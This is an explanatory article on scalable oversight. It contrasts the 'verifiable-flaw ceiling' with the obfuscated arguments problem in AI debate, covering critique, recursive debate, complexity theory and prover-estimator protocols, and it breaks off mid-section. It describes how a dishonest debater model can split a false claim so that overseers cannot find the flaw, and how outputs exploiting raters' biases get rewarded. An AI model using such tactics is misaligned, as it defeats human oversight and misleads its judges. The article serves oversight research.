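# How the verifiable-flaw ceiling differs from the obfuscated arguments problem

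## The two failures and the oversight methods in which they occur

Scalable oversight is the area of AI safety research that studies how to supervise AI systems on tasks too hard for people to check unaided. It is needed because developers train language models to produce outputs that people rate highly. This works while the rater can tell good work from bad. But a rater may approve a long technical argument or a change to a large codebase because it looks right, and training then favours whatever looks right. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, warned that a model might learn to give answers with systematic flaws that exploit raters' biases. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) makes the blunter claim that human approval does not indicate correctness on hard-to-supervise research tasks.

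A common proposal is to give the rater a second AI system, called the critic, that looks for flaws in the first system's output. The rater, who may be a person or a weaker model standing in for one, is then called the judge. The judge checks the flaws the critic points out, and the judge's verdict determines the reward or decision. This relies on flaws being easier to check than to find, as software bugs usually are.

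Software companies already work this way. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, 2025) reports that OpenAI's code-review model examines every internal pull request (a proposed code change that colleagues review before it is added) and that over 80% of developers' reactions to it were positive. That figure reflects the developers' own judgments of the comments, so it drops when they reject a correct warning and rises when they accept a mistaken one.

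This kind of help can fail in two ways even when the critic is capable. The critic may point out a real flaw that the judge cannot confirm. Or a model defending a false claim may split it into so many parts that neither model can find the wrong one, though both can detect that there is one.

### Critique, debate and recursion

Critique is the simplest method. One model answers a question, a critic describes a flaw in the answer in ordinary language, and the judge decides whether the flaw is real and how much it matters. In the plainest version that Saunders and colleagues discuss, the judge counts the answer as good exactly when the critique is invalid. In one example from their summarization data, a summary set a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critic objected that the story takes place in a video game. The judge can confirm this by finding the word "Minecraft" in the passage.

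But a critique can itself be wrong, and a judge who hears only the critic has nobody to point that out. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) notes that the objection to a critique can be wrong too, and so on, and proposes letting a second model respond. In its zero-sum debate game, both models see the question and each commits to an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and at the end the judge picks a winner.

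The paper's example is a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The exchange ends when one side resigns because it no longer expects a further statement to change the judge's mind. If it ended when the judge felt sure, a judge who had forgotten about passports would end it after Bob's first statement.

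Neither debater mentions Hawaii or the beaches. If Alice had switched to Hawaii on her second turn, she should have lost, since Bali had already beaten the answer she committed to. A debate follows a single line through a very large tree of possible arguments, in the hope that two strong opponents will pick the line that matters. This depends on the claim that, in this game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues state openly and treat as an empirical matter.

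Recursive debate applies the same idea to arguments too long for anyone to read. The debater defending an answer splits it into subclaims that together imply it, called a decomposition. One subclaim becomes the topic of the next round, where its defender splits it again, and this repeats until the debate reaches a claim small enough to judge directly. The judge rules only on this claim, called a leaf claim.

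Splitting an argument in half each round reduces 1,024 leaf claims to one after ten rounds. In the original form of recursive debate, the opponent chooses which subclaim to challenge, so the opponent has to know which half contains the error at every split.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which this goes well. A coding model submits a large pull request, and a reviewing model says that a particular function returns the wrong value on a certain input. The coding model responds by tracing the function step by step on that input. The reviewing model disputes one step, a call to a library function, saying that the library does not behave as claimed. The coding model cites the library's documentation, and the reviewing model replies that production runs a different version from the one documented. The judge now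 has to check which version is installed, which takes a minute and doesn't require understanding the pull request.

### Three questions about a flaw

That review succeeded because the critic could reliably tell flawed outputs from sound ones, the critic could locate the flaw, and the judge could confirm it once someone pointed it out. The two failures differ in which of these three conditions hold.

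| Case | Does the critic know that a flaw exists? | Does it know where? | Can the judge confirm the flaw once shown? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight works | Yes | Yes | Yes | The judge rejects the output for the right reason |
| Verifiable-flaw ceiling | Yes | Yes | No | The judge hears a true objection and cannot tell that it is true |
| Obfuscated argument | Yes | No | Often yes, but nobody can show it | The critic can only say that something, somewhere, is wrong |
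| Critic knows nothing | No | No | The question never comes up | The flawed output passes without an objection |

When the critic lacks the relevant knowledge, the remedy is a better critic, because no arrangement of debaters and judges can bring out knowledge that none of the models has. In the two middle rows, a model has the knowledge but the verdict does not reflect it, so those rows count as failures of the oversight method.

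The rows can also overlap. A critic may be unable to find a flaw that the judge could not have confirmed anyway. The judge's weakness then stays hidden until someone finds the flaw.

### When the judge cannot confirm a real flaw

Suppose the pull request has a different defect. The reviewing model names two lines and correctly says that, on the production servers' processors, a second thread can see their results in the opposite order and read a half-written record. The coding model replies that the programming language's rules forbid the reordering, and both models quote the specification. The judge is a competent engineer who has never worked on memory ordering. The tests pass because the fault shows up once in several million runs.

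The critic has shown the judge exactly where a real bug is, but the judge cannot tell that it is a bug. Accepting such objections would reward the critic for inventing similar ones about correct code. If the judge rejects them all, the coding model receives no penalty for bugs of this type. Under either policy, the reward no longer reflects whether the code works.

"Verifiable-flaw ceiling" is a descriptive label for this limit, not an established term. Saunders and colleagues describe the limit in other words, conceding that misleading critiques of good outputs may be indistinguishable from good critiques of poor ones and raising the possibility of security vulnerabilities "that a model cannot explain to humans".

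They also tried to measure something close to the ceiling, the critique-discrimination gap, which is how much better a model is at telling that an answer is flawed than at stating the flaw so that a human accepts it. The gap is broader than the ceiling, because a model can fail to state a flaw for reasons unrelated to the judge. They suspected that a model might recognise the writer of a summary by style and guess that the summary is probably flawed because that writer's work tends to have faults, without having found a specific fault. So a large gap alone does not show which of the two failures has occurred.

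Where the ceiling lies depends on the judge and on how much time the judge has. The definition of a valid critique in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) makes this explicit. A critique of an answer $a$ to a question $q$ comes with a witness $w$, meaning evidence such as a counterexample or a failing test, and it is valid when

$$\mathrm{Check}_V(w; q, a, B) = \mathrm{UPHELD},$$

that is, when a particular verifier $V$ upholds it within a budget $B$. By this standard the memory-ordering objection is invalid for our engineer and valid for a specialist, although the bug is the same. The same scheme lets a critic object that an answer is too obscure to verify within the budget, provided the critic identifies the gaps. That gives the judge something to act on, but a correct answer with a difficult justification can lose to the same objection.

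A judge's ignorance of the subject is not enough to produce the ceiling. Irving and colleagues imagine a judge who knows no category theory judging a debate about a proof thousands of pages long. The debate narrows to the inference that the free functor is unique because it is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, and forgetful functors and left adjoints are both unique. If both sides accept the premises, a judge who knows basic mathematics but not what a functor is can see that the conclusion follows.

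They expected readers to be uneasy about this, and they were uneasy themselves about whether real people can check statements full of words they don't understand. They were more worried about arguments that use concepts nobody has formalized, where a debater would first have to convince the judge that the way of reasoning is sound, which might be impossible.

In the engineer's case, splitting may reduce the dispute to one sentence in a processor manual, which the judge can read. But if the dispute depends on how three rules interact, and seeing that takes a year's experience, further splitting may produce only more statements that the judge cannot assess.

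### When neither model can find the flaw

"Obfuscated arguments" is an established name that dates from 2020, when Barnes and Christiano published *Debate update*. They studied debates between people, mostly about physics, in which an honest debater defends the correct answer and a dishonest debater defends a wrong one. They reported that the dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They credit Geoffrey Irving and others with raising the general problem several years earlier. They themselves found that people could build such arguments in natural language, and that these arguments looked much like honest ones.

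Go back to the pull request and change the defect once more. This time both models have processed enough similar changes to predict, correctly, that this one will sooner or later corrupt data. Neither can say how. The coding model defends it anyway, and its claim is "this change never corrupts data". It splits the claim in two:

1. The cache always holds the latest record.
2. If the cache always holds the latest record, this change never corrupts data.

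Together these statements imply the claim, which is false, so at least one of them must be false. If the cache always holds the latest record, statement 2 is false. If it doesn't, statement 1 is false, and statement 2 counts as true in logic because its condition is false. Neither model knows which is the case, and each would put the odds at about even. The reviewing model therefore knows that exactly one statement is false but can't do better than chance at picking which.

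Barnes and Christiano show that the debater can repeat this trick. To defend any statement X, the debater picks an unrelated statement B that is equally likely to be true or false, and claims both "B implies X" and "if B implies X, then X". Both claims are true if X is true, but if X is false, exactly one of them is false, and which one depends on B. When X is false, $d$ rounds of splitting therefore produce $2^d$ leaf claims (1,024 after ten rounds), of which exactly one is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one.

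The debaters in 2020 used a looser method than these nested conditionals. They repeatedly looked for a subclaim that would probably be true if their answer were right, had about an even chance of being true if it were wrong, and sounded like something an honest debater would say.

In the recursive debate, the reviewing model has to choose a branch ten times without any information, so its chance of reaching the false leaf is 1 in 1,024. The judge almost always receives a true statement about a small piece of code, checks it, and correctly finds nothing wrong. The judge may have no difficulty with any single leaf claim, and would have rejected the false one immediately if it had seen it. This is the clearest difference from the memory-ordering bug, where the judge was looking directly at the flaw. A specialist judge would have caught that bug, but in the obfuscated case a specialist would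 almost always receive a true statement too, and would pass it.

The judge can't simply trust the reviewing model's report that there is an error somewhere, because a dishonest reviewer can report the same about a correct pull request whose justification also runs to 1,024 leaf claims. In both cases, one side argues that an error is too unlikely to worry about, and the other argues that there surely is one but it can't tell where. Spot checks barely help, because if the judge examines 20 leaf claims at random, the correct pull request always passes and the flawed one passes about 98% of the time.

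Barnes and Christiano's definition of the problem also requires that the honest debater be unable to convince the judge that any flaw would have been found by now. When the debater can convince the judge of this, a failed search is evidence that an argument is sound, and the judge can trust arguments that survive one. Often the debater can't, sometimes because their confidence rests only on an intuition built up over many examples.

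Later definitions are shorter. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) defines an obfuscated argument as one with a flaw that is computationally intractable for both debaters to find. The dishonest debater can use such an argument to force a draw if the rules make a debater lose for failing to identify a flaw in the opponent's argument. This definition leaves open whether the debaters know the flaw exists. The table above uses the 2020 definition, which includes that knowledge, because otherwise it would group a critic that suspects nothing with a critic that knows the answer is wrong.

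Recursive debate is the method most exposed to obfuscation, because the debater defending the answer designs the decomposition and the verdict depends on one leaf. Barnes and Christiano also saw the tactic in free-form debates, but how much it added there was less clear, because a dishonest debater in an unstructured exchange can also be ambiguous or steer attention away from the weak point. The verifiable-flaw ceiling can appear in all three methods, because each ends with a judge ruling on a model's statement.

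## What complexity theory says about each failure

Complexity theory sorts problems by how much time or memory a computer needs to solve them, or to check a supplied solution. Irving and colleagues used it to estimate how far a weak judge can supervise strong models. They model the judge as an algorithm $H$ that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length, such as the square or the cube. The debaters have unlimited computing power. Neither assumption is realistic, and they call their results analogies only. The analogies still help to separate the two failures, because the ceiling comes from a weakness in $H$, while obfuscation comes from limits on the debaters.

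### The judge decides what counts as a flaw

Saunders and colleagues apply the analogy to ways of training a model. Each way relies on a different kind of human judgement, so each reaches a different complexity class, which is a set of problems of similar difficulty. In the table, $\exists x$ means "there is an $x$" and $\forall y$ means "for every $y$".

| What the person supplies | When the answer to question $q$ is "yes" | Class |
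|---|---|---|
| The answer itself, for the model to imitate | $H(q)$ | P |
| A verdict on the model's answer $x$ | $\exists x\; H(q,x)$ | NP |
| A verdict on a critique $y$ of that answer | $\exists x\,\forall y\; H(q,x,y)$ | $\Sigma_2^P$ |
| A verdict on a debate of many turns | $\exists x_0\,\forall x_1\,\exists x_2\cdots H(q,x_0,x_1,\ldots)$ | PSPACE |

P contains the problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve. NP contains those where every "yes" has a short proof that such an algorithm can check, just as a completed sudoku grid is quick to check even if it took hours to find. Co-NP contains those where every "no" has such a proof. $\Sigma_2^P$ is the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, a series of classes in which each level adds another alternation between "there is" and "for every". $\Pi_2^P$ is its counterpart for "no" answers. PSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm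 can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. These include working out who wins a board game of limited length under perfect play, and a debate is a game of this kind.

Saunders and colleagues write that the standard problem at the second level is whether there is an answer with "no recognizable critique". A true critique counts only if the judge recognizes it.

In the third row of the table, $H(q,x,y)=1$ means that the judge does not accept $y$ as a valid objection to $x$. In the memory-ordering example, a critic with unlimited power will find the true objection, but the engineer judging it doesn't accept it. $H$ is therefore 1 for that critique as well as for all the bad ones, so the buggy code counts as correct under the formula. Improving the critic makes no difference, because "for every $y$" already covers every critique anybody could write.

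At the third level, a model critiques the critique, and each further level critiques the one before it. These extra turns may narrow the dispute to a statement that the engineer can judge. If the debaters have unlimited computing power, a flaw stays above the ceiling only if the coding model can always steer the debate to a closing statement that the engineer misjudges.

The main theorem in "AI safety via debate" doesn't rule out this failure. It shows that for any problem in PSPACE, we can choose a polynomial-time judge so that perfect play in a debate of polynomial length solves the problem. That judge is chosen to suit the problem, but a company has to choose from the people it can hire. If $H$ is fixed, perfect play finds the answer that wins in front of $H$, which may be code that nobody can discredit to this engineer even though it doesn't work.

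Irving and colleagues accept that this leaves a gap. They infer from the theorem that, above some threshold of judging ability, only the debaters' ability limits debate in practice, and they treat whether people are above that threshold as an empirical question. If people are not, Irving and colleagues suggest taking majority votes, giving better judges more weight, training judges, or at least finding out which questions judges cannot handle.

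For some problems the threshold is very low. Suppose Alice claims to know how many primes there are below $2^{100}$, a range of about $10^{30}$ numbers. She must also state how many lie in the lower half. If her total is false, at least one of the two half-counts is false too, and Bob says which. Alice splits that half again, and after 100 rounds they are arguing about a single number, which the judge tests for primality. Apart from that test, the judge only adds and subtracts. This works because the counts for the two halves always sum to the total. Nobody has a comparable procedure for deciding whether three memory rules interact badly, so the example is weak evidence that our engineer is above the threshold.

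### A judge with too little time

A judge can also fail without misunderstanding anything. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) analyses a toy debate about a world described by a long list of numerical features. The question is about some function of their values. Both debaters know all the values and reveal one true value per turn. The judge updates on each by the rules of probability, but hears only $N$ from each side. If the answer depends on at most $N$ features, the honest debater can reveal them all and win. If it depends on $N+1$, the judge's error can already be large.

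Some questions are unfair to one side. Suppose ten features are each equally likely to be 0 or 1, all ten equal 1, and the question is whether they all do. The honest debater has to reveal all ten, while the dishonest debater can spend its turns on something else. If each debater gets five turns, the judge sees five ones and puts the chance that the other five are also ones at $1/2^5$, or about 3%.

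A cleverer judge would do better here. If any of the ten features had been 0, the dishonest debater would have revealed it and won immediately, so its silence is strong evidence that all ten are 1. Kovařík and Carey's judge ignores this because it treats the evidence as if nobody had selected it. But the inference works only if the opponent would know about a flaw. In an obfuscated argument, the opponent stays silent because it can't find the flaw, so the judge learns very little from its silence.

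Their dishonest debater can also stall. It reveals a feature that would be fatal to the true answer, and the judge's confidence in that answer drops to zero until the honest debater reveals another feature that fixes the problem. The fix takes the honest debater one turn, or several if the problem is more elaborate. When the turns run out, the judge goes with a first impression. In code review, this would look like a string of alarming comments that each take a page to answer.

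These cases are closest to the verifiable-flaw ceiling, since that ceiling depends on what the judge can confirm within a budget. However, the remedy is to give the judge more time, and teaching the judge more about the subject would not help. Kovařík and Carey also derive a warning sign: if swapping the debaters' speaking order changes the payoffs a lot, the debate is probably not tracking the truth.

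### How much depends on the critic

In the prime-counting debate, Bob has to know which half-count is false. The best algorithm that Irving and colleagues cite for counting primes below $2^n$ takes roughly $2^{n/2}$ steps. For $n=200$ that is about $10^{30}$ steps, or 40,000 years on a machine that does $10^{18}$ steps a second. The judge's job stays easy because the theorem assumes Bob can do that computation.

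*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows how extreme this division of labour can get. In its simplest construction, Alice writes down the output of every gate in a logic circuit, and Bob points to one gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads only that gate's address, its claimed output and its two inputs. For a circuit of $2^{20}$ gates, about a million, the address takes 20 bits and the other three values take one bit each, so the judge reads 23 bits in total. More generally, the paper shows that a judge who reads a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the input's length can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with a fixed hint for each input length.

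An ordinary computer can play Bob for a circuit of a million gates by recomputing every gate, but for PSPACE in general, Alice and Bob have to play perfectly in a game with exponentially many positions. The 23 bits are useful only if Bob has pointed to the right gate.

### Two arguments that hide their flaw

Barnes and Christiano illustrate what happens when he can't. Their question is whether RSA-2048 has any prime factors. This is a 617-digit number, the product of two large primes, that a security company published as a factoring challenge. Computers can establish quickly that such a number is composite, meaning that it has smaller factors, without finding the factors. The honest debater does this, and adds a proof that the test is always right when it reports a composite number. The dishonest debater claims that there are no factors, picks a number $X$ and splits the claim in two:

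1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor smaller than $X$.
2. RSA-2048 has no prime factor larger than $X$.

The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false. Barnes and Christiano point out that if it always knew which one to attack, it could factor the number.

The first split is easier than that. One factor of RSA-2048 is below its square root and the other is above it, so statement 2 is false if $X$ is below the root, and statement 1 is false if $X$ is above it. But the dishonest debater can split the remaining range at a point where this rule no longer helps. From then on, each correct choice of half reveals about one binary digit of a factor, and around a thousand correct choices would reveal all of it.

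The dishonest debater can reply that some step of the honest proof is wrong but that it can't tell which. A dishonest reviewer could say the same about a correct pull request.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would be a problem in a real debate. The honest debater could explain that testing whether a number is prime is much easier than factoring it, so a failure to find errors supports the honest proof but not the dishonest one. The proof that a compositeness test works is also short enough for a judge with some mathematics to read in full.

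Their second example gives the judge no such clues. It uses the splitting trick from the pull request, which replaces a statement $X$ with "$B$ implies $X$" and "if $B$ implies $X$, then $X$". Let $F$ be the false claim. The dishonest debater chooses a statement $A$ that is true with probability one half and defends $F$ by claiming $A$ and $A\Rightarrow F$, where the arrow means "implies". In the second round it defends each of these with a new coin-flip statement, $B$ for the first and $C$ for the second. That leaves four subclaims:

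- $B\Rightarrow A$
- $(B\Rightarrow A)\Rightarrow A$
- $C\Rightarrow(A\Rightarrow F)$
- $(C\Rightarrow(A\Rightarrow F))\Rightarrow(A\Rightarrow F)$

An implication is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. Suppose $A$ is false and $B$ is true. Then $B\Rightarrow A$ is false, and the second subclaim is true because $B\Rightarrow A$ is its first part. $A\Rightarrow F$ is true because $A$ is false, which makes the last two subclaims true whatever $C$ is. The other cases follow by the same reasoning.

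| Truth of the chosen statements | The only false subclaim |
|---|---|
| $A$ false, $B$ true | $B\Rightarrow A$ |
| $A$ false, $B$ false | $(B\Rightarrow A)\Rightarrow A$ |
| $A$ true, $C$ true | $C\Rightarrow(A\Rightarrow F)$ |
| $A$ true, $C$ false | $(C\Rightarrow(A\Rightarrow F))\Rightarrow(A\Rightarrow F)$ |

If the three chosen statements are independent, each row has probability one quarter. An honest debater who knows that $F$ is false but knows nothing about $A$, $B$ or $C$ can only guess.

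The honest debater could investigate every subclaim if there were only four, but after 40 rounds there are about a trillion. So whether an argument is obfuscated depends on its size relative to how much computation the debaters can do.

### From PSPACE to MA

Before they ran into this problem, Barnes and Christiano had hoped to extend debate beyond PSPACE. They had added a rule that lets a debater question a saved copy of its opponent about an earlier statement. If the debaters have unlimited computing power, this rule extends debate to NEXP, the class of problems where a "yes" has an exponentially long proof that a computer can check in exponential time. They hoped debate could verify anything that has a humanly understandable argument, even if the whole argument is far too long to write down.

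"AI Safety via Debate" expects trained models, despite their limited computing power, to have compact internal representations that let them pick the right branch of an enormous argument without working through the rest. Obfuscation defeats this because the dishonest debater designs the argument and can choose one where the honest debater's representations don't help.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters themselves run in polynomial time, we can only trust conclusions in the complexity class MA, short for Merlin-Arthur. Merlin is powerful but untrustworthy, and sends Arthur one written proof. Arthur runs in polynomial time, can flip coins, and must accept good proofs and reject bad ones with high probability.

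An honest debater with a limited budget can't be sure of finding the flaw in an argument too big to search. So the lack of a refutation is evidence that the argument is sound only if a limited search, perhaps a random one, would have found any flaw. This search and the judge's rulings together form a randomized polynomial-time procedure, which corresponds to Arthur. The opponent's argument corresponds to Merlin's proof and has to be short enough for the opponent to write.

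A reader of their post suggested that both debaters write out their full arguments at the start and then quote from each other's. Barnes replied that this works only for arguments short enough to write out, and that it yields MA rather than PSPACE.

This is a big drop, because MA contains NP but lies inside the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. Formally, a debate between limited models reaches no further than a single critique from an unlimited critic. Many complexity theorists expect MA to equal NP, the class that corresponds to a person checking an answer without help. The remaining gain is practical, because the debaters do most of the checking. No person will check a million-line argument, but a model that reads every line can find the bad one and show it to the judge. Barnes and Christiano also say that debate may verify arguments too large for unaided people, but that these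 arguments may still have to be small compared with the computation used in training.

A limit of this kind describes worst cases, and in practice a dishonest model might rarely find a decomposition bad enough to hide its flaw. But as far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, people could build such a decomposition for every physics question they were studying. They also argue that experts can often reasonably be 90% confident in an answer they couldn't justify to a layperson step by step.

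That is decent evidence that the problem is real, at least in physics. It is weaker evidence about how hard the flaws are to find, because they had not systematically shown the arguments to other experts, as Barnes told a reader who asked.

### When random checks work

If a debater can't work out where the flaw is, it can still check steps at random. Barnes and Christiano conclude that we can trust an argument only when random checking would work, either because the argument is small or because it is robust, meaning that its conclusion holds unless many steps are wrong.

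As with the pull request, 20 random checks of an argument with 1,000 steps find a single fatal flaw only 2% of the time. If the conclusion can be false only when at least 200 steps are flawed, 20 checks of an argument for a false conclusion find a flaw about 99% of the time. The chance is about 18% with 10 flaws and about 88% with 100. To catch a single flaw 99% of the time, the judge would have to check 990 steps.

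*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where the same change happens within one type of argument. Alice says a modelling assumption is justified because most published papers in a field support it. Suppose she claims that two thirds of them do. If she is wrong about the majority, at most half really do, so she has misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers. Bob picks one at random from those she counts as supportive and catches her with probability at least $\frac{1/6}{2/3}=\frac14$. With eleven picks, he catches her about 96% of the time or more, however many papers there are. But if she claims that 50 papers out of 99 support her, one false entry is enough to overturn the majority, and Bob has to check all 50 to be sure of finding it.

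They also prove that for some arguments no method does better than this kind of search. Let $1/\rho$ be Bob's chance of hitting a false subclaim in one round when he samples as well as possible. With $d$ rounds of splitting, any debate protocol needs on the order of $\rho^d$ queries to find a flawed subclaim with reasonable probability. When Alice claims two thirds of the papers, $\rho$ is 4. Three rounds of such claims require roughly 64 attempts, far fewer than the 970,299 leaf claims produced by 99 papers at every split. When a claim needs both of its two subclaims to be true, as in the formal-logic example, $\rho$ is 2 and there are $2^d$ leaf claims, so finding the flaw takes about as much work as checking all of them.

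The proof assumes that a protocol can get information about human judgement only by asking for verdicts, and cannot exploit any structure in how people judge. Li and colleagues take this as a reason to study that structure. Their protocol, like that of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, avoids the problem by making a debater lose if their argument is too fragile.

Random checks also need a reliable judge. If the judge wrongly rejects 1% of sound steps, then 20 checks produce at least one false alarm in about 18% of correct arguments. Barnes and Christiano ran into this problem with honest arguments about physics. They had expanded less than half of each argument and already had about 30 subclaims, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident in a subclaim to side with the honest debater. They thought that much confidence was probably unreasonable to expect.

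### Putting both failures in one formula

The following model is a simple illustration with made-up numbers, not a result from the literature. The critic points at one place in an output and says it is wrong. If the output is flawed, the critic points at the real flaw with probability $L$. The judge accepts a pointer to a real flaw with probability $a$ and a pointer to something sound with probability $b$. If the judge accepts the pointer, it rejects the output.

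The judge therefore rejects a flawed output with probability $La+(1-L)b$. In a sound output every pointer is wrong, so the judge rejects it with probability $b$. The difference between the two is

$$La+(1-L)b-b = L(a-b).$$

This measures how well the verdict separates flawed outputs from sound ones. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0 means the verdict carries no information.

| Case | $L$ | $a$ | $b$ | $L(a-b)$ |
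|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiable-flaw ceiling | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.0475 |
| The same, with a much better judge | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.912 |
| The same, with a perfect critic | 1 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Obfuscated argument | 0.001 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.00096 |
| The same, with a perfect judge | 0.001 | 1 | 0 | 0.001 |
| The same, with a much better critic | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.912 |

At the verifiable-flaw ceiling, a better judge raises the separation from under 5% to over 90%, and a perfect critic adds almost nothing. With the obfuscated argument, the large gain comes from a perfect critic instead, and a better judge barely helps. The value of 0.001 for $L$ is close to the 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching the false leaf after ten rounds of splitting.

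The two failures would also look different in the verdicts. At the verifiable-flaw ceiling, the judge rejects about 55% of flawed outputs and 50% of sound ones, so its verdicts look random. With obfuscated arguments, the judge rejects about 2% of both, so there seems to be no problem.

Training averages over many verdicts, which can make up for a small positive separation if the errors are independent. Saunders and colleagues note that errors from occasional carelessness stop mattering with unlimited data. If every verdict were independent, about 1,200 of them on the same output would distinguish flawed from sound with 95% reliability at this ceiling. The obfuscated argument would take more than 200,000, each from a new debate. But errors at the ceiling are unlikely to be independent. Engineers who have never worked on memory ordering will tend to misjudge the same objection in the same way,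 so asking more of them won't correct the error.

The model also leaves out that $a$ and $b$ depend on what the AI models learn to say. A false objection in familiar terms may persuade the engineer more often than a true one about processor behaviour. If $a$ is 0.40 and $b$ is 0.50, the separation is negative, and the judge rejects sound code more often than flawed code. Improving the critic from $L=0.5$ to $L=0.95$ then worsens the separation from −0.05 to −0.095.

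## Debate protocols with proofs, and what they ask of the judge

Since 2024, researchers have designed debates that models with limited computing power can play, and have proved theorems about which side wins. In terms of the formula $L(a-b)$, they try either to raise $L$, the chance that the critic points to the real flaw, or to write rules under which nobody has to find the flaw. They mostly assume the judge is accurate. Their proofs model human judgement as an oracle, a box that answers any yes-or-no question in one step without showing its reasoning. The correct answer for a leaf claim is by definition whatever the oracle answers. The theorems can therefore show that a protocol defeats obfuscation, but not that it gets past the verifiable-flaw ceiling.

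### Writing out the whole argument

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras first dealt with obfuscation by giving up recursion. Their doubly-efficient debate, published in 2024, has three steps:

1. Alice carries out the task and writes down every step. Wherever the task calls for human judgement, she writes down her prediction of what a person would say.
2. Bob points to one step that he says is wrong.
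3. The judge checks that step, asking a human at most one question. Alice wins if the step is right, and Bob wins if it isn't.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 post by members of the same team, gives the example of a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine improves learning in college students. The instructions are to find the studies, discard any with clear methodological flaws, keep the randomized trials that measured final exam performance after at least six weeks, and run the statistics. Deciding whether a flaw is "clear" takes human judgement, so Alice has to predict the human verdict on every study. If Bob disputes one of her predictions, a person reads that study.

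Bob still has to find the flaw, but now he can, because he has the whole argument and can check it line by line. The honest debater needs at most a logarithmic factor more computation than the task itself, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of answers needed from humans stays constant however long the task is.

The protocol also allows for questions on which people disagree. For these, Alice writes down the probability that a person would say yes, and the two debaters settle the answer by flipping a shared coin that lands on yes with that probability. If Bob disputes the probability, the judge asks several people and compares their answers with Alice's figure. This accounts for variation between judges but doesn't correct errors that most of them share.

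### When the written argument is too long

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* uses the extended Church-Turing thesis to answer the objection that some of what a model does can't be broken into steps a person can check. The thesis holds that an ordinary computer can imitate any physical computation with at most a polynomial slowdown. Human judgement and the model's work are both computations, so a human-checkable version of that work should exist and be only polynomially longer.

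But a polynomial increase can still be impractical. If it is cubic, a thousand steps for the model become a billion steps for a person. The post gives the example of a model that has learned efficient shortcuts from its training data, where the human-checkable justification might be about as long as the whole training set, too long for Alice to write or Bob to read.

Recursion would solve the length problem. Suppose Alice's argument takes 1,000 steps that only a model can follow, and each of these expands into 1,000 steps that a person can check. The full argument is then a million steps long. In a two-level debate, Alice writes her 1,000 steps, Bob picks one, and Alice expands only that one, so she writes 2,000 steps in total.

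Bob now has to pick the wrong step out of 1,000 that no person can check, and some may be too hard for both models as well. Alice can answer all of these harder steps so that exactly one answer is wrong and nobody knows which, as in the RSA-2048 example. Bob would have to expand every step to find it, so the protocol would no longer save any work.

The post explores one possible solution. Suppose Alice claims to know that a large number has no factors in some range. Bob secretly picks two primes, multiplies them, and asks a fresh copy of Alice about the product. Bob knows the factors but the copy doesn't, so if it can't answer, Alice probably can't answer the original question either. This works only if Bob can make problems with hidden solutions and Alice can't tell them from the real ones.

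For some problems, Bob can't make a similar puzzle with a known solution. If he is free to set the target, he can choose a solution first and then compute the matching target with a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input irreversibly. But if the target is preset, making a puzzle with a known solution is as hard as solving it. A reader also asked why Alice wouldn't just say "I don't know" to everything. According to the reply under the post, nobody had found a useful way to formalize when two problems are similar enough for her silence to count against her.

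### The rules of prover-estimator debate

Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues first described in 2025 and corrected in July 2026, is a recursive debate in which the opponent no longer chooses the subclaim to pursue, and so doesn't have to know where the flaw is. Alice, the prover, splits the claim and also picks the subclaim to pursue. Bob, the estimator, only says how likely the subclaims are to be true. A debate goes like this:

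1. Alice answers the question yes or no, and Bob states the probability that the answer is yes. The program running the debate draws yes or no at random with Bob's probability, and Alice gets a small reward if the draw matches her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too low, too high or about right. She then splits the claim into $q$ subclaims, with a rule for working out the claim's answer from theirs.
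3. Bob gives a probability to every combination of answers to the subclaims. This also fixes a probability for each subclaim on its own.
4. The program draws one combination at random from Bob's probabilities and applies the rule. Alice gains or loses depending on how the result compares with the probability that Bob stated earlier.
5. Alice picks one subclaim, and the debate returns to step 2 with that subclaim and Bob's probability for it.

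After $d$ splits, a human judges the leaf claim, and this verdict replaces the random draw. Write $p$ for Bob's earlier probability and $z$ for the result, which is 1 for true and 0 for false. Let $s$ be 1 if Alice said "too low", −1 if she said "too high" and 0 if she said "about right". With $k$ splits left to play, counting the current one, Alice's reward is

$$r_k=\rho^{-k}\,s\,(z-p),$$

and Bob gets the opposite amount. The number $\rho$ measures how fragile an argument is, and the designers fix in advance how much fragility they will tolerate. The factor $\rho^{-k}$ makes the stakes grow by a factor of $\rho$ each round. With $\rho=4$ and five splits, they are as follows.

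| Stage | Most that Alice can gain |
|---|---|
| Opening answer | 1/4,096 |
| First split | 1/1,024 |
| Second split | 1/256 |
| Third split | 1/64 |
| Fourth split | 1/16 |
| Fifth split | 1/4 |
| Judge's verdict on the leaf claim | 1 |

### Winning without finding the flaw

Suppose Alice defends a false claim by splitting it into 12 statements that must all be true for the claim to hold. Exactly one is false, and neither she nor Bob can tell which.

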